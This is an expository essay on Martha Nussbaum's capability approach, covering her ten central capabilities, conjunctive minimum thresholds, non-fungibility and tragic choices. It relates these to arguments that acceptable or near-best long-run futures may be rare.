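# Capability thresholds: does requiring many minimums at once leave few acceptable futures?

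## What a capability is, and what it means to require several at once

The capability approach is a framework in moral philosophy and development economics for judging how well people's lives go by what they are able to do and be, rather than by the more usual measures of income or satisfaction. The Indian economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the idea in lectures in 1979 (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Sen's Capability Approach*), and the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of basic justice on it. Nussbaum holds that a society is minimally just only if every citizen is above a minimum level in each of ten central capabilities. Sen uses neither a fixed list nor minimums of that kind. The difference matters beyond development policy because a standard that people must meet on every item at once looks harder to meet as items are added, and some philosophers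 now argue on related grounds that very good long-run futures are rare.

### Functioning and capability

A functioning is something a person actually is or does, such as being nourished, being literate, travelling or voting. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning, whether or not they use it. Sen usually illustrates the difference by comparing a person who is starving with one who is fasting, and Nussbaum (2011) repeats the example in *Creating Capabilities*. Neither person is eating, so their functioning is the same as far as nutrition goes, but their capabilities differ because only the fasting person could eat.

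Having a real opportunity takes more than being allowed to do something and owning the right goods. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, describes two people with identical bicycles, one of whom has a disability that stops her from riding, so they have very different freedom to move about. National income can similarly mislead about people's opportunities. In the 1984 figures Sen used, South Africa had a national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years, and China had $310 and 69 years. Length of life is strictly a functioning, but Sen treats it as decent evidence of a capability because nearly everyone who can live longer chooses to.

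A person's opportunities also have to be available together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* describes a poor single parent in a country with little public support. She could feed her family by taking a job with long hours and a long commute, or she could stay at home and look after her children properly, but she could not do both.

A threshold is the minimum level of a capability, not of income, that a standard requires. In a 1985 lecture printed in The Tanner Lectures on Human Values (2024), Sen pointed out that entertaining friends, or keeping up with what other people are talking about, costs more in a society where most people have cars and television sets. A fixed capability threshold can therefore require a higher income as a country gets richer.

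Nussbaum distinguishes three kinds of capability. Basic capabilities are the innate faculties that make later training possible. Internal capabilities are what a person has developed from them, such as learned skills, bodily fitness and confidence. Combined capabilities are internal capabilities together with political, social and economic conditions in which the person can choose the functioning. Nussbaum observes that many states educate people well enough to speak about politics and then repress political speech, so those people have the internal capability but lack the combined one. The same is true of an immigrant who is able to take part in politics but has no legal right to. Nussbaum concedes that the line between internal and combined capabilities is blurry, since people typically acquire an internal capability through some kind of exercise and may lose it when they get no chance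 to use it.

Her thresholds apply to combined capability, so each one requires both an ability and the opportunity to use it, and a government can fail a citizen on either. The thresholds do not vary with talent. Someone with weaker innate faculties has the same claim as anyone else and should get more help to reach the same level.

### Vasanti

*Creating Capabilities* opens with the story of Vasanti, whom Nussbaum met in India in the late 1990s. The opening pages are excerpted in a magazine article, *What Makes Life Good?* (Nussbaum, 2011). Vasanti was in her early thirties and lived in Ahmedabad, a large city in Gujarat. Her husband gambled and spent the household money on drink. When it ran out, he had a vasectomy for the cash that the state government was offering to encourage sterilisation. That left Vasanti without children, and a childless woman is more exposed to violence at home.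 Her husband grew more abusive, and the police didn't help her. Eventually she left him and went back to her own family.

Vasanti was lucky that her family took her back. Poor families are often unwilling to take back a married daughter, especially one who took a dowry with her, and many women who leave end up on the street with no living except sex work. Her father, who had made parts for Singer sewing machines, was dead, but her brothers ran a car-parts business in his old shop, and she lived there. She earned a little by using one of his old machines to make the eyeholes for the hooks on sari tops. Her brothers then lent her the money for another machine, which rolled the edges of saris. She took the loan but disliked depending on them.

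Then she discovered the Self Employed Women's Association (SEWA), founded by the activist Ela Bhatt, which offers poor women credit, education, health care and a labour union. With its help she got a bank loan and paid her brothers back. When Nussbaum met her several years later, she had repaid almost all of the loan. She was planning to learn to read and write in a SEWA programme, and she and a friend, Kokila, were working against domestic violence in her community. Vasanti is a Brahmin and Kokila is from a lower caste, and Nussbaum thinks their friendship would have been very unlikely without SEWA.

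Financially, the SEWA bank loan only replaced the loan from her brothers. But her brothers could have demanded repayment at any time, or turned her out of the house. She could count on the SEWA loan even if she displeased them, as long as she worked regularly and kept up the payments. Her position changed most when she switched loans, but a record of her income would show very little of that change.

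Vasanti now had work, credit, a friend and a way out of a violent marriage, but she still could not read. Nussbaum includes literacy in one of the ten central capabilities, so Vasanti remained below at least one threshold. How much that shortfall should count against her gains depends on how one combines the dimensions of a life.

### Four ways of combining dimensions

An outcome meets a conjunctive standard only if it meets every requirement. Nussbaum's standard is conjunctive across both capabilities and persons, so ten thresholds for a million citizens make ten million conditions, and a good average doesn't make up for failing any of them. Other rules include adding up the scores on the different dimensions (usually after weighting them), multiplying them, and using only the lowest.

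The table applies all four rules to two imaginary societies, Ashby and Brook. For simplicity, everyone within a society is in the same position, scores run from 0 to 10, and the conjunctive standard sets a threshold of 4 on each dimension.

| | Ashby | Brook | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 10 | 2 | |
| Education | 3 | 7 | |
| Political voice | 3 | 7 | |
| **Adding** | 16 | 16 | Level |
| **Multiplying** | 90 | 98 | Brook ahead |
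| **Taking the lowest** | 3 | 2 | Ashby ahead |
| **Conjunctive standard** | Fails | Fails | Neither passes |

The same six scores give four different verdicts, depending on the rule. Adding is the simplest compensatory rule, meaning one where a gain in one dimension can make up for a loss in another. Ashby's eight-point lead in health exactly cancels its two four-point deficits. Multiplying is also compensatory, but it penalizes uneven scores, and a single zero makes the whole product zero. Brook comes out ahead because it has one poor score and Ashby has two. If only the lowest score counts, Ashby's excellent health and Brook's schooling are both irrelevant. Under the conjunctive standard, each score only has to meet its threshold, so the size of a surplus is also irrelevant.

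The rules also need different amounts of information. Suppose a statistician marks health out of 20 instead of 10, so that Ashby gets 20 and Brook gets 4, though nothing in either place has changed. The sums become 26 and 18, which breaks the tie, and the lowest scores become 3 and 4, which reverses the order. The products double to 180 and 196 and keep their order. The conjunctive verdict also stays the same, provided the threshold for health moves from 4 to 8. Adding needs an exchange rate between health and education, and choosing one is, in Sen's words, "inescapably evaluational". A conjunctive standard needs no exchange rate, but setting its thresholds also requires a value judgement. On the original scale, Ashby passes and Brook fails if every threshold is 3, but both pass if every threshold is 2.

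This simple pass-or-fail test does not distinguish one failure from another. If Brook raised its health score from 2 to just under 4, it would still fail. Such progress still matters to Nussbaum. Where a government cannot yet get people over a threshold, she wants it to move them closer right away, for instance by equalising access to primary school before it can offer everyone secondary school. So the conjunctive standard determines whether a society has reached the minimum, but comparing societies that have not reached it requires another rule.

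Adding a requirement to a conjunctive standard can never let more outcomes through. Let A₁ be the set of outcomes that meet the first requirement, A₂ the set that meet the second, and so on. The outcomes that pass a standard with n requirements are the ones that lie in all n sets:

A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

With one more requirement, the passing set is the overlap of this set with Aₙ₊₁, and an overlap cannot contain anything that was not in the original set. It follows that the joint probability, the probability that all thresholds are met together, cannot rise when the list gets longer. (A sum behaves quite differently. If the pass mark is a fixed total and no score is negative, an extra dimension can only help.)

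Adding a requirement may also leave the passing set unchanged, if every outcome that already passes meets the new requirement too. Adding "being able to read" to Nussbaum's list as an eleventh item would exclude nothing, because literacy is already part of her fourth. At the opposite extreme, the single parent in the Stanford Encyclopedia's example earns enough in some outcomes and cares for her children in others, but there is no outcome in which she does both. Most additions presumably fall between these cases, and where they fall is an empirical question. An added requirement cannot enlarge the passing set if the earlier thresholds stay fixed, but lengthening the list while lowering the minimums may enlarge it.

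### Just, acceptable, near the best

Three questions about a society or a future are easy to confuse, but answering one does not answer the others.

Nussbaum asks whether a society is minimally just. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she described her work as "a minimum threshold conception of justice". On her account, a just society must bring every citizen above the ten thresholds, but this may well not be enough, since she leaves open how a society should handle inequalities above the minimum. Her thresholds are entitlements that citizens hold against a government, and each nation specifies them for itself within limits.

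In this report, a future is acceptable if it meets every threshold of the standard under discussion, even if it is far from the best possible future. The standard might be Nussbaum's, one with thresholds too lenient to amount to justice, or one that covers beings other than humans.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the value possible for humanity. They compare futures with a "best feasible" future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future has at least 90% of that future's value, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%. They define these percentages using gambles. If a coin flip between a best feasible future and near-term extinction is better than getting some third future for certain, the third future has less than half the value of the best feasible one and is not mostly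 great.

That is a very high bar, and a future can miss it while going well by ordinary standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who live at peace and are free to do almost anything that does not harm others. Such a world would probably pass every threshold on Nussbaum's list, though the description does not mention whether its inhabitants have any say in how they are governed. Yet on moral views that count value in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal society across the whole Milky Way would reach only about one part in 20 billion of the best feasible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. A contributor to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, which concerns the series that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, warned against thinking of futures with a tiny fraction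 of the best feasible value as barren or hollow.

A future can also be near-best but unacceptable by Nussbaum's standard. On the same resource-counting views, a civilisation that filled nearly every galaxy with flourishing lives but denied the people of one planet any political voice would lose almost none of its value. So an argument that near-best futures are rare does not by itself show that acceptable ones are rare.

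Adding a required threshold cannot increase the number of acceptable futures. Whether requiring many at once leaves few depends on which thresholds are truly required, how likely people are to miss each one, how much those misses tend to occur together, and whether anyone is working to prevent them.

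## Nussbaum's ten central capabilities and their minimum levels

Nussbaum has published several versions of her list. The table condenses the version in *Creating Capabilities* and adds an example of someone below each threshold.

| Central capability | What a person must be able to do | Someone below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Life | Live to the end of a life of normal length | A child dies of measles because her district has no vaccine |
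| 2. Bodily health | Be healthy, with enough food and adequate shelter | A family sleeps in the street |
| 3. Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from violence, and make her own sexual and reproductive choices | A husband beats his wife and the police do nothing |
| 4. Senses, imagination and thought | Use an educated mind freely, and have pleasurable experiences | A woman of thirty has never had the chance to learn to read |
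| 5. Emotions | Love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear blighting her development | A child grows up in an orphanage where no carer stays long |
| 6. Practical reason | Form her own idea of a good life and plan for it | A girl's parents choose her faith, work and husband, and she has no way to refuse |
| 7. Affiliation | Live with other people, and have their respect as an equal | Shops in a town turn away black customers |
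| 8. Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and the natural world | A family has no park or open land within reach |
| 9. Play | Laugh, play and enjoy leisure | A woman works a full shift and then does all the housework, every day |
| 10. Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms | A woman has the legal right to vote but risks a beating if she leaves the house |

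These are meant to be clear cases, since each country draws its own exact line.

### How an item earns its place

Nussbaum's list contains the capabilities that people need for a life worthy of human dignity. She does not derive it from human nature alone, because some of the capacities people are born with are bad and some abilities they could learn are trivial. A society does a child no wrong by leaving her capacity for cruelty undeveloped, or by not teaching her to whistle "Yankee Doodle Dandy" while standing on her head. In Nussbaum's view, people keep their dignity whatever happens to them, but some living conditions are unworthy of it. Nussbaum (2008), in *Human Dignity and Political Entitlements*, compares such conditions to unjust imprisonment, which does not reduce a prisoner's worth but stops him from using his abilities.

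Dignity can require things that a person would be satisfied without. A child with Down syndrome might be quite content without much schooling, but when American courts opened the public schools to children with severe cognitive disabilities, they relied at crucial points on the idea of dignity.

Nussbaum concedes that dignity is a vague idea and does not want to treat it as a self-evident foundation. To show that something belongs on the list, one has to trace its connections with entitlements that people already recognise. For centuries, for example, people did not see that a wife's right to refuse her husband sex was a crucial part of bodily integrity. The argument for that right draws on her health, her emotional life and her equality as a citizen and worker. The philosopher Paul Weithman objects to the common argument that people are entitled to something because withholding it would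 violate their dignity. He thinks such arguments ultimately depend on other arguments for the same entitlements. Nussbaum could accept much of this, since she says that the parts of her theory support one another. Even so, an appeal to dignity alone will not settle whether an eleventh item belongs on the list.

Play is a good test of the list, because many people who accept health and literacy will wonder why leisure is on it. Nussbaum gives two reasons. First, many women work a "double day" of a job followed by housework and care for children and elderly relatives, and this burden keeps them from jobs, politics, friendship and good health. Second, she holds that play is part of what makes a human life worthwhile, apart from anything else it leads to. The first reason would not justify a separate threshold by itself. If exhaustion mattered only because it damaged women's health and kept them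 out of politics, the thresholds for health and political control would already cover the harm. Play needs its own threshold only if someone with health, friends and a vote but no leisure would still lack something that dignity requires. The case for that threshold therefore depends mainly on the second reason, which Nussbaum states only briefly.

A different doubt concerns the eighth item. Kao, in *Feminism Embraces the Sewing Machine*, quotes the philosopher Susan Wolf, who finds it absurd to worry about people's relationship to nature when they are starving. Nussbaum can agree that food should come first, because she accepts that governments may have to set temporary priorities. But Wolf's point doesn't show that a society has done enough once everyone has eaten.

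Nussbaum offers the list as a proposal that anyone may contest. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics*, she argued in 1995 that the list was static, but she has since accepted that it could change. Kao reports that she regards some items, such as bodily integrity, as more settled than others, such as relations with other species. Levine, in *introducing the Capabilities Approach*, thinks a list is useful mainly because critics can object to particular items, or add some, and give their reasons. Nussbaum wants to keep the list short so that people of very different religions and philosophies can accept it. She therefore thinks it should contain only some central preconditions of a dignified life, rather than everything valuable, and leave people to fill in the rest.

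### Necessary but not sufficient

Since all ten thresholds are necessary for justice, a society that misses even one falls short. Someone whose government violates her constitutional right to religious freedom has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other respect. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) writes that a society that neglects one capability to promote the others has shortchanged its citizens, however rich it is.

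A society might clear every minimum and still fail the test of the American philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are justified only if they raise the level of the worst-off. Nussbaum does not say whether he is right. Kao lists other questions that Nussbaum leaves open, including redistribution between nations and justice between generations. Justice between generations could matter a great deal over the long run. A society might bring every living citizen above the ten thresholds by using up resources that later generations will need, and the list alone gives no grounds for condemning this.

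"Every citizen" includes people who can never exercise some of the capabilities on their own. Nussbaum insists that a woman with a profound cognitive disability is entitled to a vote, like everyone else. If she cannot use it unaided, a guardian should help her or, as a last resort, vote on her behalf. Allowing for guardians makes the standard easier to meet than requiring each person to exercise every capability alone.

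### When enough means equal

Nussbaum argues that for some capabilities, including voting and religious freedom, a person has enough only if she has as much as everyone else. A country that gave women half as many votes as men would show them disrespect, even if half a vote gave them some influence. For religious freedom, she gives the example of a working week that leaves Christians free on their holy day, while employers may fire Jews and Seventh-day Adventists who refuse to work on Saturdays. These minorities have some religious freedom, but less than the majority. Nussbaum thinks unequal shares of any political entitlement insult the people who get less.

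She doubts the same is true of housing. Decent, ample housing may be enough, and insisting that everyone have exactly the same kind might overvalue possessions. Education falls somewhere in between. She cites Justice Thurgood Marshall's argument, in a case about Texas public schools, that plainly unequal opportunities raise an issue of fairness even when every child is above a minimum. She tentatively concludes that adequate education may require equality or something close to it.

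These two sorts of threshold differ in whether one person's surplus can put others below them. Whether a family has adequate housing depends on its own home, so a neighbour's mansion doesn't put it below the threshold. But if a government gives one group a second vote each, everybody else falls below the threshold of equal political control, even though they keep their own votes. Some items mix the two sorts. The tenth requires equal property *rights*, which is much less than equal property.

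Equality can be easier to achieve than adequacy. A single electoral law can give every citizen one vote, whereas adequate housing takes a home for each household. But Nussbaum requires more than the law, because a capability is a real opportunity. She approves of India reserving a third of village council seats for women, which goes well beyond letting them stand for election.

### Practical reason and affiliation

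Nussbaum says that two of the ten capabilities, practical reason and affiliation, organise and pervade the other eight. They organise the others because planning a life involves choosing among them and ordering them, and because citizens deliberate about policy together. They pervade the others because the other eight are worthy of human dignity only in a form that includes these two. A government that feeds people well but gives them no say over their food or health treats them like infants. Jobs are inadequate if nobody has considered how people will relate to one another at work, and so is health care that ignores patients' need for privacy. The thresholds concern opportunity, so someone who freely joins the army or a strict religious order does not fall below the threshold for practical reason by obeying commands.

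This raises a problem for anyone counting the requirements. Let E be the set of societies that meet the other eight thresholds in this full sense, and let P and A be the sets that meet the thresholds for practical reason and affiliation. If a society cannot meet the eight without also meeting these two, then E lies entirely inside both P and A, and

E ∩ P ∩ A = E

In that case, listing practical reason and affiliation separately rules out no additional futures, so there are effectively eight requirements. The overall standard is no easier to meet, though, because each of the eight is stricter.

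Meeting the other eight thresholds in the full sense seems to secure much of practical reason and affiliation, but probably not all. A woman's doctor and employer might treat her with every respect while her neighbours shun her. She might choose her meals, her treatment and her job without ever having had a chance to question the way of life she grew up in. If meeting the eight did fully secure practical reason and affiliation, there would be fewer requirements, but no more futures would meet them. The implication in the other direction is firmer. Someone with no opportunity to plan any part of her life has none of the other capabilities in the form that dignity requires, so she falls below all ten thresholds, which means the ten are not separate requirements in either case.

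### Does the number ten matter?

The number also depends on where Nussbaum draws the lines between items. Affiliation has two lettered parts, one about living with other people and one about self-respect and equal treatment. Control over one's environment has a political part and a material part. Counting these parts separately gives twelve requirements, and dividing bodily health into health, food and shelter would give more. Some items also overlap. Freedom of speech appears under thought, affiliation and political control, so a law banning political speech pushes people below three thresholds.

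Nussbaum has herself changed the boundaries between capabilities. In the 2000 version that Kao reprints, affiliation includes being able to "work as a human being", in relationships of mutual recognition with other workers. By 2003 she had moved this clause to the material part of control over one's environment. An employer who treats his workers like machine parts puts them below the seventh threshold on the old list and the tenth on the new one, so the society fails under both versions.

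In general, dividing an item does not change which societies pass, as long as each part was already required. (It would if good food could offset poor shelter within a single item, but Nussbaum's wording suggests that people need both.) Dividing items can, however, greatly change a careless estimate of how likely a society is to pass. Suppose someone gives each item a 90% chance and multiplies the chances, assuming that the items are independent. The same society then has a 43% chance of passing with eight items, 35% with ten and 28% with twelve. The mistake is to give each part the probability of the whole item. If there is a 90% chance of meeting both parts of affiliation, the chance of meeting each part must be at least 90%. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the philosopher Bernard Williams asked what makes something a capability. An argument that relies on the number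 of thresholds needs an answer to that question, or at least a reason to divide the list one way rather than another.

### Paternalism

Any list of what everybody needs can be criticised as paternalistic. Nussbaum's main reply is that governments should secure capabilities and let citizens choose their functionings. The Old Order Amish, a Christian community that avoids politics, do not vote. They can support everyone's right to vote, but compulsory voting would violate their convictions. Nussbaum also wants governments to provide health insurance, parks and accurate health information, but not to penalise people who prefer to live unhealthily. She supports bans on smoking in public places only because the smoke harms others.

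Nussbaum makes exceptions. Children have to go to school because they will need the education to choose as adults. Governments also may not charge people for respectful treatment. In her example, the state gives each citizen a dime, which they can either keep and be publicly humiliated or hand back in return for respectful treatment. Nussbaum would forbid the offer, so here the state must actually treat people with respect, whatever they choose. Other capability theorists would allow more exceptions. The philosopher Richard Arneson thinks governments may push people into healthy lifestyles, and Robeyns (2011), in *Martha Nussbaum's Creating Capabilities*, argues that the capability approach in general leaves room for such policies.

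The distinction between capabilities and functionings answers the worry that the state will tell people how to use their opportunities, but the state still decides which opportunities to provide. A woman who would rather pay less tax than have a public park gets the park anyway. Nussbaum accepts this because she does not think existing preferences can decide what belongs on the list. People who have grown up with second-class status often come to want no more than they have. The distinction does not settle the remaining disagreement, which is about when one may discount what people say they want on the grounds that injustice shaped it.

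### Cultural bias

Critics also suspect that a list drawn up by an American philosopher will reflect American values. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, the philosopher Alison Jaggar faults Nussbaum for paying too little attention to unequal power. Nussbaum relies on Rawls's political liberalism, which holds that a state's basic principles should be ones that people with different religions and philosophies can each accept for their own reasons. Rawls called such agreement an overlapping consensus. Nussbaum points out that the framers of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights agreed that human beings are ends and not merely means, despite their profound religious and philosophical differences.

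She also leaves the details to each country. Free speech laws that suit Germany might be too restrictive for the United States. And she separates justifying the list from imposing it, since she would allow sanctions or military force only in response to grave crimes against humanity. She will not let each country write its own list, however. The United States does not recognise a fundamental right to health care, and in her view that does not make it right. (Sen's objections to a fixed list are a separate matter.)

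The legal philosopher Iris van Domselaar sees a tension in this position. *Public Reason and the Central Human Capabilities* (2025) sets out the tension and tries to resolve it. Nussbaum presents the list as the outcome of sound moral reasoning, but she wants citizens to specify it without favouring any one moral or religious doctrine. If citizens disagree about whether a policy is compatible with human dignity, a majority vote may only reflect majority opinion, while a state that applies the correct account of dignity has taken sides. The article proposes that citizens be free to bring in any moral principles, provided that nobody's principles carry more weight than anyone else's and that citizens remove contradictions. This treats the participants evenly, but many different minimums could meet the consistency requirement.

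Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, doubts that Nussbaum's methods for choosing the capabilities can yield liberal principles. Brooks (2021), in *Are Capabilities Compatible with Political Liberalism?*, thinks Nussbaum's conception of capabilities can meet objections that Rawls raised against Sen's.

The more freedom countries have to interpret the list, the less it reflects any one culture, but also the less it rules out. Kao worries that endless local revision could slide into the relativism that Nussbaum rejects, and van Domselaar notes that an "adequate" level might differ considerably between societies. Two countries with identical schools could therefore get different verdicts if one sets its education threshold at the end of primary school and the other at the end of secondary school, provided both choices fall within Nussbaum's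 limits.

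## Why plenty of one capability cannot make up for too little of another

Nussbaum (2011) holds in *The Central Capabilities*, the second chapter of *Creating Capabilities*, that a nation cannot make up for too little of one capability by giving people more of another, or by giving them money. On her view, a country may decide, within limits, how much schooling is enough, but it may not provide good hospitals instead. Because capabilities are non-fungible in this way, her standard is conjunctive, meaning that a country must meet every minimum.

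Money can still help someone gain a capability she lacks. Suppose a government gives a cash grant to a woman whose husband beats her. If she uses it to rent a room and leave him, the money has helped her gain bodily integrity. But if she has nowhere to go and he keeps beating her, she is richer but still below the threshold for bodily integrity, however large the grant.

### Three similar claims

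Suppose Tom owes £100 to Ann and £100 to Ben. He can't settle both debts by paying Ann £200, even though the debts are perfectly comparable and neither takes priority. This is true even if he has only £100 and must choose which debt to pay. Likewise, Nussbaum's claim that plenty of one capability can't make up for too little of another doesn't imply that capabilities can't be compared, that some take priority over others, or that all the minimums can be met at once, though people might confuse it with these claims.

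Capabilities can be compared even if plenty of one cannot make up for too little of another. Nussbaum thinks that reducing them to a single numerical scale distorts them, but people can compare things without such a scale. A mother may be certain that starving would be worse for her son than missing school, and still deny that feeding him takes care of his education. In *Nussbaum*, a utilitarian critique of her theory, Stein (2009) argues that she is committed to comparing capabilities across the threshold because, on his reading, she gives any shortfall below a threshold priority over any gain above one.

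Nussbaum claims that plenty of play cannot make up for poor health, nor can excellent health make up for having no time to play. This is different from saying that one capability always comes first. If health always came before play, a government should accept any loss of leisure for the slightest improvement in health.

The last is that trade-offs are never permissible. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum treats entitlements as side-constraints, limits on what a government may do in pursuit of overall well-being. For example, a government may not take away anyone's freedom of speech to make the country richer. But she allows that an emergency might justify suspending some entitlements, though she thinks politicians have done much to discredit the idea. A government may be right to close schools during an epidemic, but it still owes the children an education.

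The comparison with debts is imperfect because Ann and Ben are different people, whereas one person can have both health and leisure and may be glad to give up some of one for more of the other. Nussbaum leaves people free to make that trade, but says the government may not make it for them by withholding the opportunity for leisure.

### Surpluses

Trading some of one capability for more of another may be acceptable as long as both stay above their thresholds. Suppose capabilities are scored from 0 to 10 with thresholds of 4, and everyone in a town scores 5 for health and 7 for play. The council then closes some sports grounds to pay for a clinic. If the scores change to 7 for health and 5 for play, the town still meets both thresholds. If they change to 9 and 3, it falls below the threshold for play, although the total is 12 in every case.

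Someone could accept all of Nussbaum's thresholds and still let a gain in one capability make up for a loss in another, as long as neither falls below its threshold. Nussbaum leaves open whether to allow this. Voting and religious freedom are exceptions because the threshold for each is equality, so no one has a surplus to trade. A government could not, for example, give a region better hospitals in return for half its votes, because its people would then fall below the threshold for voting.

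### The obvious question and the tragic question

In a tragic choice, every option leaves someone below a threshold she is entitled to reach. In *The Costs of Tragedy*, Nussbaum (2000) distinguishes two questions that a choice may raise: what to do (the obvious question) and whether any option is free from serious moral wrongdoing (the tragic question).

Her opening example comes from the Indian epic the *Mahabharata*, and Nayak (2015) discusses it at length in *Wisdom and the Tragic Question*. The warrior Arjuna is about to fight an army led by his cousins, who have usurped the throne. Many of the people he will have to kill are blameless relatives, teachers and friends, but he would also do wrong by deserting his own side. His adviser, Krishna, has a clear answer to the obvious question, which is that Arjuna must fight, and thinks the tragic question just gets in the way. Nayak points out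 that a choice can be tragic even when the right action is clear, and that a difficult choice need not be tragic. Someone who agonises over two good job offers will not wrong anybody by taking either.

In a cost-benefit analysis, an economist adds up the gains and losses from each option, usually in money, and recommends the option with the largest net gain. Nussbaum accepts that this helps with the obvious question. She objects that it does not help anyone ask or answer the tragic question, and often hides it by making the obvious question seem like the only one.

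Netting costs against benefits also hides what kind of cost is involved. Economists often measure a cost by how much people would pay to avoid it. Nussbaum observes that some motorcyclists would pay a lot to ride without a helmet, whereas many citizens would pay little for the right to vote. Yet losing the vote is an injustice, while a helmet law takes away nothing that justice requires. She calls the loss of the vote a distinctive kind of cost, one that no citizen should have to bear. Putting a very high price on the vote might change which option comes out ahead, but the net total would still not show that the losers are owed something.

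Stein doubts that Nussbaum can accept cost-benefit analysis while denying that it needs a common scale of value. He seems right about any analysis that produces a net figure, since every item must be in the same units. Nussbaum could instead list each option's consequences in their own terms, but someone would still have to judge which list is better.

Someone who chooses the best option available can still fail to give another person what they are owed, though one might also object that nobody does wrong by making such a choice. In Bill Moyers's interview *Martha Nussbaum*, Nussbaum discusses the Greek king Agamemnon, who sacrifices his daughter. She thinks he pretty clearly has to do it, but that choosing correctly doesn't entitle him to think all is well. When he says that it may be for the best, the chorus calls him mad. He had a good reason for his choice, because the alternative was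 worse, but that does not cancel what he owed his daughter.

In public policy, the person who makes a choice is often not the one at fault. Parents who take a child out of school because they cannot otherwise feed him may not be to blame. But the child still goes without schooling that the state owes him, and the state should try to keep other parents from facing the same choice.

### School or wages

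Nussbaum gives the example of poor parents in Gujarat, India, who may feel they have to keep their children out of school because the family can't survive without the children's wages.

Suppose a family needs 100 rupees a day to live on. The parents earn 85 between them, and their son could earn 20. If he works, the family has 105 rupees but he gets no education. If he goes to school, they are 15 rupees short. On Nussbaum's account, either choice wrongs someone, whereas an economist would naturally ask how to trade off the schooling against the food.

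The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a nutritious midday meal, which Nussbaum says more than made up for the lost wages. In the invented family, suppose the meal saves the parents 25 rupees a day on their son's food. They now need 75 rupees and earn 85, so they have 10 to spare if he goes to school, compared with 5 if he works. With flexible hours he might also earn a little. (A meal can save a family only what it would have spent on feeding that child, so it might not be enough where a boy's wages also feed his younger sisters.)

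Nussbaum credits the school meal programme with almost eliminating illiteracy in Kerala, and she reports that the Supreme Court of India then made midday meals compulsory in all government schools. She does not separate the programme's effects from those of Kerala's other policies, so the literacy rate alone is weak evidence of what the meals did. But the example shows that a conflict between the thresholds for food and education can depend on how a state runs its schools. The programme gave parents at least one option that met both thresholds, where before they had none, and nobody had to decide how much food a year of school was worth.

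Nussbaum finds similar conflicts in rich countries. Some American welfare rules require a poor single mother to accept full-time work even when she can't get good child care. Many Americans also have to choose between leisure and a decent standard of living, including the health benefits that come with a job. Nussbaum suggests that family leave and public care for children and the elderly could resolve some of these conflicts. She believes a solution will usually exist if the list of capabilities is wise and the thresholds are reasonable.

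### Are tragic options impossible to rank?

Economists typically assume that a chooser can rank every state of affairs against every other. As Nussbaum reports his view, Sen thinks tragic cases show that this assumption is mistaken, because in such cases we cannot rank one option above the other. Any good ranking will therefore have gaps. (Sen has a wider theory of such rankings, which he calls partial orderings.)

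Nussbaum agrees that demanding a complete ranking is probably misguided, but she denies that every tragic case involves a gap in the ranking. In Aeschylus's play *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles chooses to kill his own brother. Nussbaum thinks this was a horrible wrong but that the alternative, the destruction of the whole city, was clearly worse, so his options can be ranked even though both are wrong.

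So whether a choice is tragic and whether the options can be ranked are separate matters, and all four combinations seem possible:

| | One option is clearly better | Neither option is clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| **Some option wrongs nobody** | Buying the same medicine from the cheaper supplier | Building either a concert hall or a swimming pool in a town where everyone is above every threshold |
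| **Every option wrongs somebody** | Eteocles kills his brother to save the city | A poor district can afford either a refuge for beaten women or its first school |

Nussbaum and Sen may disagree less than it first appears. To show that a complete ranking is impossible, Sen needs only one pair of options that nobody can rank. The case of Eteocles is a counterexample only to the stronger claim that tragic options can never be ranked, and Nussbaum says only that Sen is mistaken if he holds it. Someone can therefore insist on all ten thresholds and still think that some ways of missing them are much worse than others.

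### One person's leisure

It is harder to defend Nussbaum's position when a tiny shortfall stands in the way of an enormous gain. Suppose a laboratory could improve the health of a million people, but only by making a technician called Maria work such long hours that she falls just below the threshold for play. She has not volunteered. (If she had, she would still have the opportunity for leisure, and there would be no shortfall.)

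First imagine that the million people have a disease that will kill them young. They are below the threshold for life, so the laboratory faces a tragic choice. Nussbaum can treat it like the case of Eteocles. Making the drug is clearly better, but Maria still has a claim to the time off she lost.

Now imagine that all million people are already above every threshold, and the drug would give each of them ten extra years of vigorous life beyond the normal span. The only shortfall is Maria's. According to Stein, Nussbaum gives such shortfalls absolute priority. He quotes her 2006 book *Frontiers of Justice*, where she says a society may not pursue overall advantage in a way that slights any citizen's claim to the central capabilities. She is slightly less strict in *The Costs of Tragedy*, where she finds "an extremely strong case" for rejecting an option that violates an entitlement when other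 options do not, and can hardly see what would justify keeping it unless the list or the thresholds were badly designed. It seems to follow that the laboratory should give up ten million years of healthy life for a few hours of Maria's leisure.

In practice, there would nearly always be a way around this. Money cannot replace Maria's leisure, but a million people who each stand to gain ten years could easily pay a second technician. The case is a real test only if nobody else can do her job. Nussbaum might also reply that if such a small shortfall blocks such a large gain, the threshold is probably too high. But a threshold no longer protects anyone if officials can lower it whenever meeting it requires a large sacrifice.

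Without those ways out, absolute priority is very hard to believe. But we can reject it and still hold that capabilities are non-fungible. The laboratory should make the drug, even though the extra years other people gain do not give Maria what she was owed. By making it, the society does what is best overall but falls slightly short of full justice.

Even if acceptable futures turn out to be rare, many of the unacceptable ones might be very good. A future in which everyone else flourishes but Maria falls a few hours short of the leisure threshold is unacceptable, just as a future of mass starvation is.

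### When there is not enough for everyone

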